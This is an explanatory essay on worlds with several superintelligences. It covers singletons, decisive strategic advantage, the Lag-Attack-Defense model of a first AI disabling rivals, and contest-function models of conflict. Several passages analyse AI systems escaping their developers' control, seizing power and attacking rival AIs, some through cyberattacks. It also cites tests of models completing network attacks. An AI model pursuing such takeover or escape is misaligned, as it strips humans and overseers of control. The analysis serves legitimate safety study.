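# Worlds with Several Superintelligences: Conflict, Cooperation and the Rule of the Strongest

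## What is a world of several superintelligences, and what is in dispute?

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Much of the writing on the subject is about what a single superintelligence would do with the world. But companies in more than one country are developing advanced AI separately, and more than one of them may build a superintelligence. If none of these systems could control the others, each would have to deal with rivals roughly like itself, and humans would be the weakest party. Researchers disagree about whether such a world could last, whether the superintelligences would fight or reach agreements, whether competition would change the systems themselves, and what the strong would leave to everyone else.

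The words "nearly every" exclude a chess program, however well it plays. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also distinguishes superintelligence from artificial general intelligence, which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. A superintelligence might surpass people in intelligence by as much as people surpass frogs.

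### One power or several

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) used the word "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligence that nobody could thwart. They also include a moral code whose followers favour one another, provided that monitoring and enforcement work well enough for holdouts to gain by joining. A world government would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth.

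All of these arrangements can solve coordination problems for the whole world, such as stopping an arms race that every participant would rather avoid. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton, and pointed to the long historical trend from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. This is fairly weak evidence, because many of those earlier units merged under pressure from outside rivals, and a world-spanning order would have no such rival.

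A multipolar outcome is a lasting situation in which several independent powers exist and none can control the rest. It is harder to analyse than a singleton. *Superintelligence 17* (2015), Katja Grace's reading guide to part of Bostrom's later book on the subject, explains that a forecaster needs to know how the agents interact as well as everything required to forecast a singleton. Each power's actions depend on what it expects the others to do, so even a complete list of their goals and abilities would not be enough to predict the outcome.

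Writers count powers differently. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count superintelligences. They call an outcome unipolar if one superintelligence shapes the future and multipolar if several do, whether as partners or enemies. Bostrom counts decision-making agencies, so ten superintelligences under a treaty that none of them can break would be a singleton by his definition but multipolar by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's. Bostrom's count is more useful for questions about power, because what matters to any party, inside or outside the treaty, is whether anyone can still refuse to comply.

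An actor could become a singleton by gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of the world against all opposition. The lead required depends on the opposition, so a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, as the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with such a lead could turn international relations from anarchy, where no authority stands above the states, into hierarchy. If the state's superintelligence escaped its control, the superintelligence might take the top place itself.

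An actor can have a decisive advantage and choose not to use it. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, gives the example of the early Cold War, when only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Some senior officers wanted to attack before the Soviet Union caught up, but Eisenhower recoiled at the expected number of dead. Pimpale concludes that an option its holder would never use should not count as a decisive advantage. That makes sense for predicting what a democracy will do, but with superintelligences it seems safer to assess ability and willingness separately, since nobody can assume that a machine would share Eisenhower's horror. Pimpale also thinks a decisive lead is less likely if AI improves over months or years rather than hours or weeks, because several projects would be advancing at the same time.

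### Strangers, few or many

Superintelligences that emerge independently, from different developers, would start with different goals, no shared design and no built-in reason to trust each other. Two copies of one system, by contrast, share a design, so each can predict the other fairly well by considering what it would do itself. Independence is a matter of degree, since developers read one another's papers and hire one another's staff. Even identical systems would have a reason to fight if each wanted the same resource for itself or its own user.

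*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that current training methods do little to prepare an AI to deal with other agents. Developers train a system on a fixed body of text, tune it against a frozen measure of reward and grade it on tests that do not react to it. These methods treat other agents, if they include them at all, as part of the environment. The paper argues that a superintelligence built this way would probably cooperate badly, because the others around it would adapt to whatever it did. Yet the paper also gives the example of pricing algorithms that learn in the same market, which can come to hold prices above the competitive level without any explicit communication. So systems with no built-in trust may still come to cooperate in some sense, in this case at the customers' expense.

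The method of analysis depends on how many powers there are. When there are only a handful, game theorists model each one's options and what it gets from every combination of moves, because even in a group of five, one member can decide the outcome by changing sides. In a population of billions, hardly any single choice matters, so economists study wages and prices, and evolutionary theorists study the share of the population that carries some trait. Bostrom uses this second approach in the part of his book that Grace summarises. Without needing to know any particular AI's plans, he concludes that, given cheap machine substitutes for human labour, light regulation and secure property rights, wages fall to about the price of the substitutes and the owners of capital receive all the income. He also concludes that if newcomers can draw on a common pool of resources, the population grows until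 the resources run short.

*Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, a talk from December 2025, compares coalition politics to frequency-dependent selection in ecosystems. When a species becomes very common, other species have a reason to specialise against it, and its advantage shrinks. In coalition politics, someone pulls ahead and the rest band together, and Millidge describes frequency-dependent selection as what this turns into when there are very many players. The likeness is partial, because predators don't need to agree with each other, while a coalition needs its members to agree and the front-runner can try to buy some of them off.

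Software's ability to copy itself also makes it hard to count the powers in such a world. A million copies that pursue one goal under one plan amount to a single power, but they become separate powers if their goals drift apart.

### Four terms from game theory

An *equilibrium* is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing alone. If everyone else drives on the right, a driver who switches to the left will crash. Driving on the left would work just as well if everyone did it, so the same drivers and roads allow two equilibria. In other situations the possible equilibria differ sharply in how good they are and for whom, as Trivedi and colleagues stress, so the stability of an arrangement is no evidence that it is good.

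The *disagreement point* is what each party gets if bargaining fails. Suppose two neighbours dispute a strip of land worth £10,000. In court each has an even chance of winning and would spend £3,000 on lawyers, so each can expect £5,000 − £3,000 = £2,000. Both would do better to settle on any division of the land's value that gives each more than £2,000, so they have the remaining £6,000 to bargain over. A neighbour whose sister would act as their lawyer for free can expect £5,000 from a trial, and can hold out for more. The disagreement point may also be worse than what a party had before the two met. If one neighbour held the strip undisputed until the other moved in, that neighbour had land worth £10,000 and can now expect only £2,000 if bargaining fails.

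War, like this lawsuit, destroys some of what the sides are fighting over, so there is usually a settlement that both would prefer. The puzzle is why they sometimes fail to reach it. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this bargaining model to people and AIs. He argues that two causes of failure are especially likely between them, which are poor information, since it is hard to measure what an AI can do, and trouble committing to a settlement.

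A *credible commitment* is a promise or threat that others have good reason to think its maker will carry out. A tenant's promise to leave a flat undamaged is more believable if the landlord holds a month's rent as a deposit, because breaking the promise would cost the tenant money. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might allow countries to bind themselves in ways they cannot today. They rightly expect this to help coercion as well as cooperation, since a threat its maker cannot take back is also a commitment.

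The *discount factor*, usually written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a party values a gain one period from now relative to the same gain today. For example, a garage could overcharge a regular customer by £300 this year, but would then lose the £50 of profit that the customer brings every year afterwards. Those lost profits are worth £50 × δ/(1 − δ) today. That is £450 if δ = 0.9, which makes honesty more profitable than cheating, but only £200 if δ = 0.8, which makes it less profitable. The two are equally profitable at δ = 6/7, or about 0.86. The factor also includes the chance that the relationship will end anyway, so a mechanic about to retire has less reason to be honest. A superintelligence that expected a rival to destroy it within the year would also have less reason to be honest.

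### Three claims inside "might makes right"

People who say that "might makes right" in a world of superintelligences can mean at least three things. They may mean that whenever the parties divide something, the more powerful get more. They may mean that the strong have no reason to heed the weak. Or they may mean that strength justifies the result.

The difference between the first two readings matters most to the weakest. Suppose that people hold one hundredth of the total strength. If shares are proportional to strength, people receive one hundredth of the wealth that superintelligences could produce, which might be enough for a comfortable living. If the strong have no reason to heed the weak, people receive nothing.

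*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the bleaker of these predictions. In its example, two AIs respect each other's possessions and trade by negotiation. But it argues that they have no need to treat most of the Earth's resources as belonging to people, who could not put up much of a fight, just as people never respected the property of dodos. The argument depends on people having no leverage, meaning nothing they can withhold and no harm they can inflict. Whether people have leverage is a question of fact, and the answer may change over time.

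In Plato's *Republic*, the orator Thrasymachus appears to defend the claim about justification when he says that justice is nothing other than "the advantage of the stronger". Scholars still disagree about what this means, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Callicles and Thrasymachus* favours reading it as an exposé of justice rather than a definition. On this reading, rulers make laws that suit themselves and call obedience just, so those who obey serve the rulers' interests instead of their own. Thrasymachus also calls the tyrant perfectly unjust, which would be odd if he believed that power makes conduct right.

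Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *The Social Contract* (1762) gives the classic argument against the justifying claim. If force created right, right would pass to whoever became stronger, and disobedience would become legitimate as soon as it was safe. A right that ends when the force behind it ends adds nothing to that force. A robber with a pistol gives a traveller a prudent reason to hand over a purse, but no duty to do so. So even if strength settled every division and the strong could ignore the weak without loss, that would not make the outcome just.

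Rousseau also made the practical point that nobody is strong enough to remain master forever by force alone. A power that rules by strength has to stay the strongest. The relative strength of superintelligences might change quickly, which could give today's leader some reason to care how it treats the others. The following sections use models and experiments to test whether it would, and whether shares follow strength.

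### What people expect

Expectations about such a world fall roughly into four groups. Some writers expect one power to win. In the reasoning Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein set out, the first AI with enough power would use it to keep others from gaining as much, and would succeed if its attack was ready before a latecomer's defence. Others expect AIs with different goals to merge by handing control to a common successor that pursues a compromise between those goals. A third group expects a balance like the nuclear stand-off described in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, in which fear of retaliation discourages each side from striking first. A fourth expects competition to reshape all the powers, whatever they wanted at the start, because the variants that spread fastest come to make up most of the population.

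A balance might hold for a while and then give way to one of the other outcomes. Conquest and merger both end in a singleton, a single remaining power, so someone who forecasts a singleton could expect either that the others will be destroyed or that they will agree to join it.

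## Would the first superintelligence stop the others from emerging?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the first superintelligence to try to stop others from emerging, because a rival could later interfere with almost anything the first wanted to do. In their Lag-Attack-Defense model, whether it would succeed depends on how long an attack takes, how long a defence takes, and how far the second AI is behind the first.

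### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

Two AIs come into existence one after the other. Each goes through a takeoff, which ends when it is pursuing its own goals freely and is able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence. It need not be superintelligent by then, though the authors expect any survivor to become so. An attack means any action that permanently disempowers a rival with no defence in place. The model has four durations:

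- takeoff time (TT), which is the same for both AIs
- lag time (LT), from the start of the first AI's takeoff to the start of the second's
- attack time (AT), which an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack
- defence time (DT), which an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence

If we count days from the start of the first takeoff, the first AI can strike on day TT + AT, and the second has its defence ready on day LT + TT + DT. A single power results if the strike comes first, which means TT + AT < LT + TT + DT. Takeoff time (TT) cancels, leaving AT < LT + DT.

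Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and the second AI finishes its takeoff 90 days after the first. The first AI can strike 60 days before the second finishes its takeoff, so there is only one power, however quickly the second could have built a defence. Now suppose an attack takes 120 days, the lag is 30 days and a defence takes 45. The second AI is safe after 30 + 45 = 75 days, 45 days before the attack is ready, and the world has several powers. Because the second AI starts later, it must be able to prepare a defence faster than the first can prepare an attack, by enough to make up for the lag.

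The lag also matters more when both AIs work faster. If the AIs in the second example did everything three times as fast, an attack would take 40 days and a defence 15. With the same 30-day lag, the defence would be ready on day 45, which is too late, and there would be one power. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example in which slowing both AIs saves the defender. An attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, so the attacker wins by one day. If scarce resources make both attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days and the defence is ready after 126. They therefore suggest limiting the resources of all such AIs as one way to end up with several powers, which they think is safer for people.

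The claim that takeoff time cancels out conflicts with one of Bostrom's arguments. In his example, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss in a note, one project has a six-month lead, and the climb from human level to strong superintelligence takes a year. Reaching the crossover, the point after which the AI's own work drives most of its improvement, takes the first nine months. The leader finishes the climb in month 12, three months before its rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom concludes that this enormous difference in ability would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

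This difference has no effect in the model, because an attack's success depends only on whether the defence is finished. That seems too strict. A much more capable leader could probably plan its attack faster, and it might get through a much weaker rival's finished defence. The model could easily include the first effect as a shorter attack time. The second needs a different model, in which the chance of success depends on relative strength, and the paper accepts that the shape of the takeoff would then matter.

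### Where the figure of 0.92 comes from

Nobody knows these durations, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also show how to use the model with probabilities. A single power is certain if either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time. Someone who can assign probabilities to the possible orderings of the three durations can add up the probabilities of those that guarantee a single power. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the example of a person who is confident that the lag will be months and that attack and defence will take days, with defence about twice as fast as attack.

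| Order, longest first | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | One power |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | One power |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | One power |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | One power |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |

The first four rows add up to 0.92, which is a lower bound because the last two might also produce a single power. But the two rows with the longest lag contribute 0.90 of this, so the total is mostly a restatement of the assumption that rivals will be months apart and attacks will take days. It is meant to illustrate the method.

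Their other method gives each duration an average and a standard deviation (a measure of spread). If the lag averages 15 days, the attack time 30 and the defence time 3, with standard deviations of 3 days for lag and attack and 1 day for defence, the defender is ready 12 days early on average. The chance of a single power is then only about 0.003. If the standard deviations were three times as large, the chance would be about 0.18. Real uncertainty about superintelligences is surely wider still, so confident answers from this model in either direction deserve suspicion.

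Computer security offers a provisional reason to think that attack will be faster than defence. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and attacker and defender each have the resources to find one. The defender has only a 1 in 100 chance of having fixed the flaw that the attacker found. A defender who can find 95 of the flaws has a 95 in 100 chance, so heavy investment may shift the advantage to defence.

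Defenders can also lose time between publishing a security fix and getting it to users. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 test of the Chinese model GLM 5.3. The model turned public fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Defence time therefore has to include delivering a repair as well as devising it. Developers could shorten it by finding and fixing flaws before anyone releases a dangerous AI. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call this a defence head start.

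### Uncertainty, early strikes and more rivals

In the simple model, the first AI always attacks. In a more realistic one, it would compare the value of winning, of attacking and failing, and of leaving its rival alone. Suppose these are worth 100, 40 and 60. Attacking is then the better choice if the chance of success is above one third. If a failed attack were worth 0 instead, the chance would have to be above 60%. If a failed attack would leave the AI no worse off than not attacking, any chance of success would be enough.

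Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect winning to be worth far more than either alternative, and conclude that the first AI will nearly always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty, such as losing a valuable trading partner. Much depends on the AI's goals. An AI that could satisfy its goals with a modest share of the world's resources would gain little from destroying its rival, and they suggest designing AIs this way.

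The second AI might also strike first. It would succeed against a leader that was building a defence if the lag between their takeoffs plus the time an attack takes were less than the time a defence takes (AT + LT < DT). If an attack takes 40 days, the lag is 30 days and a defence takes 100, the second AI strikes 70 days after the leader's takeoff, 30 days before the leader is safe. But a leader that chose to attack instead would have struck on day 40, before the second AI could. According to the paper, this risk will deter the second AI from attacking, and the leader will rarely choose defence, because a failed attack leaves it about as well off as a successful defence.

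That last step works only because the model has a single round. In reality, a leader that had spent its time on a failed attack might have no defence against a rival with a new reason to strike back.

An AI may also not know whether it is first. Suppose an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 45. The AI knows that the gap between it and its rival is 180 days, but thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind. An attack would succeed if it is ahead and fail against a defending rival if it is behind, so its chance of winning is about half, whereas an AI that knew it was ahead would be nearly certain to win. Not knowing also makes defence more valuable, since a rival may already be preparing to strike. Several companies developing AI in secret could easily be in this position.

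More rivals make conquest harder too, since the leader has to beat every one of them in time. If it had a 0.92 chance against each of five rivals and these chances were independent, its chance of beating all five would be about 0.66. They probably would not be independent, because an attack that works on one rival's software may well work on the others'. But the leader would also have to divide its resources.

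### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that AIs cannot bargain with each other. The paper justifies this by citing the same two obstacles that Goldstein sees to bargaining between people and AIs, poor information and difficulty committing to a deal. It accepts, however, that the gains from trade might make a deal worthwhile, which would make an outcome with several powers more likely.

The all-or-nothing rule also leaves out partial victories. A strike that destroyed a rival's data centres and set it back six months would count as a failure, even though it would add six months to the lag before a second strike. The authors suggest replacing the rule with contest functions, which turn each side's resources into a chance of winning.

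Human action is perhaps the largest omission. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum post about nuclear-armed states, describes a government that secretly builds a superintelligence and gets caught. Its rivals might threaten it until it agrees to a joint project, or they might accept token concessions and give it the extra months it needs. The post notes that foreign governments did not inspect the Soviet biological weapons programme until two years after a defector exposed it. It puts the chance of one nation in control at about 17%, several at 25% and the destruction or disempowerment of humanity at 58%. These figures are one person's guesses, but rivals could plausibly intervene in this way, so a lead is useful only while other states don't know about it or fail to act.

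### Would a small lead grow?

Millidge argues that a small lead would become decisive only if the leading AI could double its capability, by improving itself, in much less time than separates it from its nearest rival.

If every doubling in capability takes the same time, the ratio between the leader and its rival stays constant, because the rival grows at the same rate from a later start. With a gap of four months and a doubling time of four months, the leader is always twice as capable. With a doubling time of one month it is 16 times as capable, and with one week about 130,000 times. The ratio widens only if each doubling comes faster than the one before. If doublings slow down because improvements get harder to find, the rival gradually catches up.

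Millidge doubts that the doublings will be fast enough. Early arguments for a sudden takeoff assumed that an AI would think at about the clock speed of a computer chip, billions of steps a second, but present models produce at most a few thousand tokens (short pieces of text) a second. Training a successor commonly takes three to six months, so a leader in a close race could complete very few rounds of improvement. Returns also seem to diminish, since each further reduction of the same size in a model's error rate needs about twice the resources of the one before. Chips and power stations also take months or years to build, no matter how capable the AI is.

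All of these arguments have decent replies, some of them from Millidge. An AI might learn continuously, as people do, without anyone training a new model from scratch. Developers can also change the software around a model, such as its tools and memory, much faster than the model itself. And progress can stay exponential for decades, as it did for the power of chips under Moore's law.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) replies that progress could speed up even if each discovery is harder than the last. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The computation in the largest AI training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to roughly a third each year. Refinements after the main training add perhaps another factor of three, for a total of more than 30-fold a year. Once AI does as much research as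 people do, total research effort will grow far faster than it ever has. The paper estimates that a century's worth of technological progress would take less than ten years.

This is a good argument for rapid progress, but a weaker one for a single winner. A century of progress in a decade is about ten times the normal speed, but if every leading developer speeds up equally at about the same time, none of them pulls ahead. The acceleration favours one power only if the leader keeps the gains to itself. Some acceleration is already visible. A study in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, merged very-high-effort code on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later.

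### How far apart are the developers now?

The leading American companies are very close in capability. In data that Epoch AI published in May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 on an index of general capability, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. Eight points corresponded to about four months of progress, so all four were within roughly a month and a half of each other, and the margins of error overlapped. By November, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top.

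The same is true of hacking, the skill most relevant to an attack. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever recorded, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are further behind. Epoch AI put their average lag at four months in May, and their average lag in hacking at six to seven months in October. Most of the best ones are Chinese, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven.

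Recent reports disagree about whether Chinese AI models are catching up with American ones. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from September 2026, cites an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that the gap was about 4.4 months and narrowing. By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap could reach nine months. The United States had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese firms, and American companies had made it harder to train rival models on the outputs of their own. On a widely used index of capability, the best open model was three points behind in September, and the best Chinese model was 18 points behind in November. However, the index changed its tests in between, which may explain part of the jump.

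These figures also measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, that can differ from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Mozilla estimated that the length of task a model can complete doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. At those rates, a follower 4.4 months behind would need only about 3.1 months to reach the leader's present level. A follower short of chips might need much longer. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that even a company that could copy a rival's methods on the day of release would need a training run of perhaps three months, during which the leader would advance further.

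On Millidge's test, present gaps are far too small for anyone to pull away. Closed models are 4.4 months ahead of open ones, and the length of the tasks models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so closed models handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. To be ten doublings ahead with the same lead, or about a thousand times as capable, the leader would have to double its capability every 13 days. Against a rival a month and a half behind, it would have to double every four or five days. Task length is only a rough measure of power, and companies may have much stronger unreleased models, but either rate would be an enormous acceleration from doubling every 5.5 months.

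The Lag-Attack-Defense model is less reassuring because a leader can win without widening its lead. If it could disable a rival in a week, a six-week lead would be more than enough. The fastest method Millidge considers is a cyberattack on the rival's computers, either to delete its AI or to spoil its training with subtle errors. He thinks political or economic methods would take longer than the months available.

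Current models are already good at part of this. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes an AISI test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. But the network had no active defenders, and disempowering a company for good is much harder than breaking into it, because the company may have copies of its models elsewhere and a government behind it. Open-weight models are even harder to eliminate, because thousands of people may hold copies. Disabling every serious rival seems likely to me to take months, at least for the first systems to try it. If so, gaps of weeks between rivals make an outcome with several powers more likely, and 0.92 is much too high as a forecast.

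### A second transition

Even if several powers survive the first race, Bostrom argues that a later technological transition could still produce a single winner if it were steep enough to give one of them a decisive strategic advantage. In his example, the first machine intelligences are emulations, detailed software copies of human brains, and none dominates. The emulations then do the research that leads to a self-improving AI, and whoever builds it first takes control.

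The risk of a single winner could add up over time. If each major transition had a 20% chance of producing one, the chance that several powers would remain after five transitions would be about 33%. But the surviving powers would have learned from the first race and would presumably watch each other closely, so later transitions might be less dangerous.

Millidge identifies one such transition in advance, the settlement of space. He expects defence to have the advantage over very long distances, so whoever settles a distant region first would probably keep it. A power that could stop its rivals from launching probes would eventually hold nearly everything, even if those rivals survived on Earth. But it might have to keep up the blockade for thousands or even millions of years, until its own settlements were too well established to dislodge.

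## Can an unequal balance of power last?

Suppose several superintelligences survive the first race, and some are stronger than others, but none can yet defeat all the rest. That could change if the strongest grows faster, keeps gaining from fights, or gets help from others against a third party. Economists have modeled each possibility, mostly with countries or political factions in mind.

### How growth treats a gap

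As with rival developers, if two powers grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio of their sizes stays constant. To model growth rates that depend on size, suppose a power of size Y grows by kYᵖ a year, with the same k for every power. If p = 1, all powers grow by the same percentage. If p is above 1, larger powers grow by a higher percentage than smaller ones, and if p is below 1, they grow by a lower percentage. In the table, the larger power starts at twice the size of the smaller one and grows by 5% in its first year.

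| Effect of size on growth | Ratio at the start | After 10 years | After 19 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns (p = ½) | 2 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| No effect (p = 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Increasing returns (p = 2) | 2 | 3 | 21 |

With increasing returns, the leader's share of the total rises from 67% to 95% in 19 years. The formula makes the leader infinitely large in year 20, so some physical limit must slow it down before then.

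In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson uses the p = 2 case to examine whether the leading country in AI could end up with more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone. Countries' output has recently grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If AI and robots could do all human work, a country could turn output into more labour and labour into more output, and its growth would keep speeding up. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect this.

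Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the other countries traded among themselves, they would form a larger economy and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. This might be possible, since Forethought notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The ratio of American output to everyone else's is now about 1 to 3, and an eightfold rise would make it 8 to 3, giving the United States a little over 70% of world output.

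A country that produced more than half of the world's output would still depend on others for essential goods such as chip-making machines. But if a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, that country would still produce more than half of the total. If its economy doubled every few weeks, it would also recover quickly.

Copying is a better objection, because a follower can adopt a technology without repeating the research, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. Forethought expects a lot of copying by default, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the leading country. For example, American AIs would earn the most by telling German workers how to build robots in German factories, which would leave the robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales.

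A reader commenting on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks will become rare once AIs do the research, since no human will know the secrets and no human spy can join the staff. The reader thinks that even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the world if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. This argument is partly persuasive for superintelligences. A single AI, unlike a country, also has no competing companies that want to sell to foreigners. But rivals can learn a lot from products without a spy, and an AI that sold nothing would have to build its whole economy alone.

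Forethought imagines a company that has a nine-month monopoly on the best AI and starts with $1 trillion of machinery. To overtake the rest of the world, which owns roughly $400 trillion, the company would have to double its machinery every month, reaching $512 trillion. The essay's original estimate for the period just after human-level AI was one doubling a year, although according to a later note, faster doubling is more plausible.

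A country could make a temporary lead permanent by taking resources in space. Once technology reaches its limits, followers catch up, and a country with 90% of world output would lose that lead. If it had already taken 90% of the solar system's resources, it would keep them. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* argues more generally that a long period of changing leaders is unlikely, because if several powers held a decisive advantage in turn, at least one would probably use it to make its position permanent.

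### What superior strength buys in a fight

Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, apply contest functions to wars, lawsuits and lobbying. The result can stand for a side's chance of winning or for its share of the prize. If side A spends a and side B spends b, a common version gives A a chance of

ψaᵐ / (ψaᵐ + (1 − ψ)bᵐ)

Here m is the decisiveness of the contest, or how much it helps to outspend the other side. ψ is A's chance of winning when both sides spend the same. It may differ from one half because one side has better technology or more favourable geography. With ψ = 0.2 and m = 1, A would have to spend four times as much as B for an even chance.

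The gap between today's leading American companies gives a realistic example. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates a rate of progress at which a lead of a month and a half is equivalent to having about 1.5 times as much training computation. If the same ratio applied to fighting strength and neither side had any other advantage, the leader would win 60% of the time with m = 1, 69% with m = 2 and 98% with m = 10. Nobody has measured m for a conflict between AIs, so we don't know whether such a lead would be a slight advantage or an overwhelming one.

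A conflict fought over many separate battles would probably have a higher m than one that depends on a single blow, because luck tends to average out. If the battles are independent, a side with a 60% chance of winning each one has a 73% chance of winning most of nine and a 98% chance of winning most of 101.

The formula above depends only on the ratio of the two sides' spending. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer compares it with a formula that depends on the difference. Under the ratio formula, total disarmament cannot last, because even the smallest force wins everything against an unarmed rival. Under the difference formula, a tiny force would beat an unarmed rival only slightly more than half the time. Arming may then not be worth the cost, so both sides may stay peaceful, or one may submit.

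Growth also matters more in the difference version. Suppose A spends 20 and B spends 10, and A's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−0.1(a − b))), or 73%. If both double their spending, A's chance rises to 88%, and if they double it again, to 98%. In the ratio version with m = 1, A's chance is 67% at all three levels of spending. So a moderate advantage might become decisive even when all powers grow at the same rate.

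### Why the weaker side may fight harder

Hirshleifer (1991) argues in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer combatants often improve their relative position, because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting. This runs against the intuition that the strong would grow stronger at the expense of the weak.

*The Paradox of Power* (Heley 2022) restates the model and gives its equations. Each side divides its resources between production and fighting. Everything they produce goes into a common pool, and the ratio formula (with ψ = ½) divides it between them. In the simplest version, the pool is the sum of what the two sides put into production. A side that moves one unit from production to fighting makes the pool one unit smaller, but bears only its own share of that loss. A side with a small share of the pool therefore loses little by fighting more.

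Suppose that the stronger side has 100 units and the weaker has 20. With m = 1, the weaker side does best to spend all 20 on fighting, and the stronger side's best reply is to spend 29. That leaves a pool of 71, of which the stronger side gets 42 and the weaker 29. The weaker side ends up with more than it started with, and a ratio of 5 to 1 has shrunk to about 1.4 to 1. The outcome changes as force becomes more decisive:

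| Decisiveness (m) | Stronger side's income | Weaker side's income | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 29 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 49 | 17 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 59 | 8 | 7.2 |

In this example, the stronger side improves its relative position only if m is above about 3.

The paradox depends on the common pool. If the stronger side could protect most of what it produced, the weaker side would gain much less by fighting. In the model, the loser also ends up with a smaller income, whereas a superintelligence that lost a war might not survive.

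Papazyan (2025), in *Power Consolidation in Groups*, models power as something that players build up over time, and finds that the weak may give up. If one of three players is far ahead, the other two have little incentive to compete. They also cannot catch up quickly, because each addition to their power is harder to gain than the last, and the leader ends up as dictator. If all three start out closely matched, they all have strong incentives to keep pace. The growing difficulty of adding power then stops anyone from getting far ahead, and power stays evenly spread.

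Rising costs may do less to limit AIs, because the thousandth copy of a program costs about as much to make as the first. The cost per copy rises only when chips or electricity become scarce.

### When rivalry without a ruler breaks down

In the 1991 model, the two sides fight over what they produce but keep their original resources. An AI, however, could capture a data centre and use it in the next fight. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) analyses conflicts in which the parties seize and defend resources and no higher authority regulates them. He argues that such anarchy can be stable, but only if force is not too decisive and everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive. Otherwise it gives way to a hierarchy or to formless disorder.

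Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, puts the breaking point of Hirshleifer's model at a decisiveness above 1. To see why, suppose that two powers always spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting, and that each fight divides all the resources between them for the next round. The new ratio is then the old ratio raised to the power m. If one side starts with twice as much as the other, the ratio develops like this:

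- with m = ½, it falls to 1.4, then 1.2, then 1.1
- with m = 1, it stays at 2
- with m = 1.5, it rises to 2.8, then 4.8, then 10, then 33

Hausken gets a different result when each side is a group whose members would rather leave the fighting to others. Rivalry can then be stable even if m, the decisiveness of force, is above 1, although it becomes easier to upset as m rises. Countries and armies have this free-rider problem. A superintelligence running a million copies with a single goal would not, so Hirshleifer's original model probably fits it better. If so, an unequal balance between superintelligences would be more fragile than one between countries at the same m.

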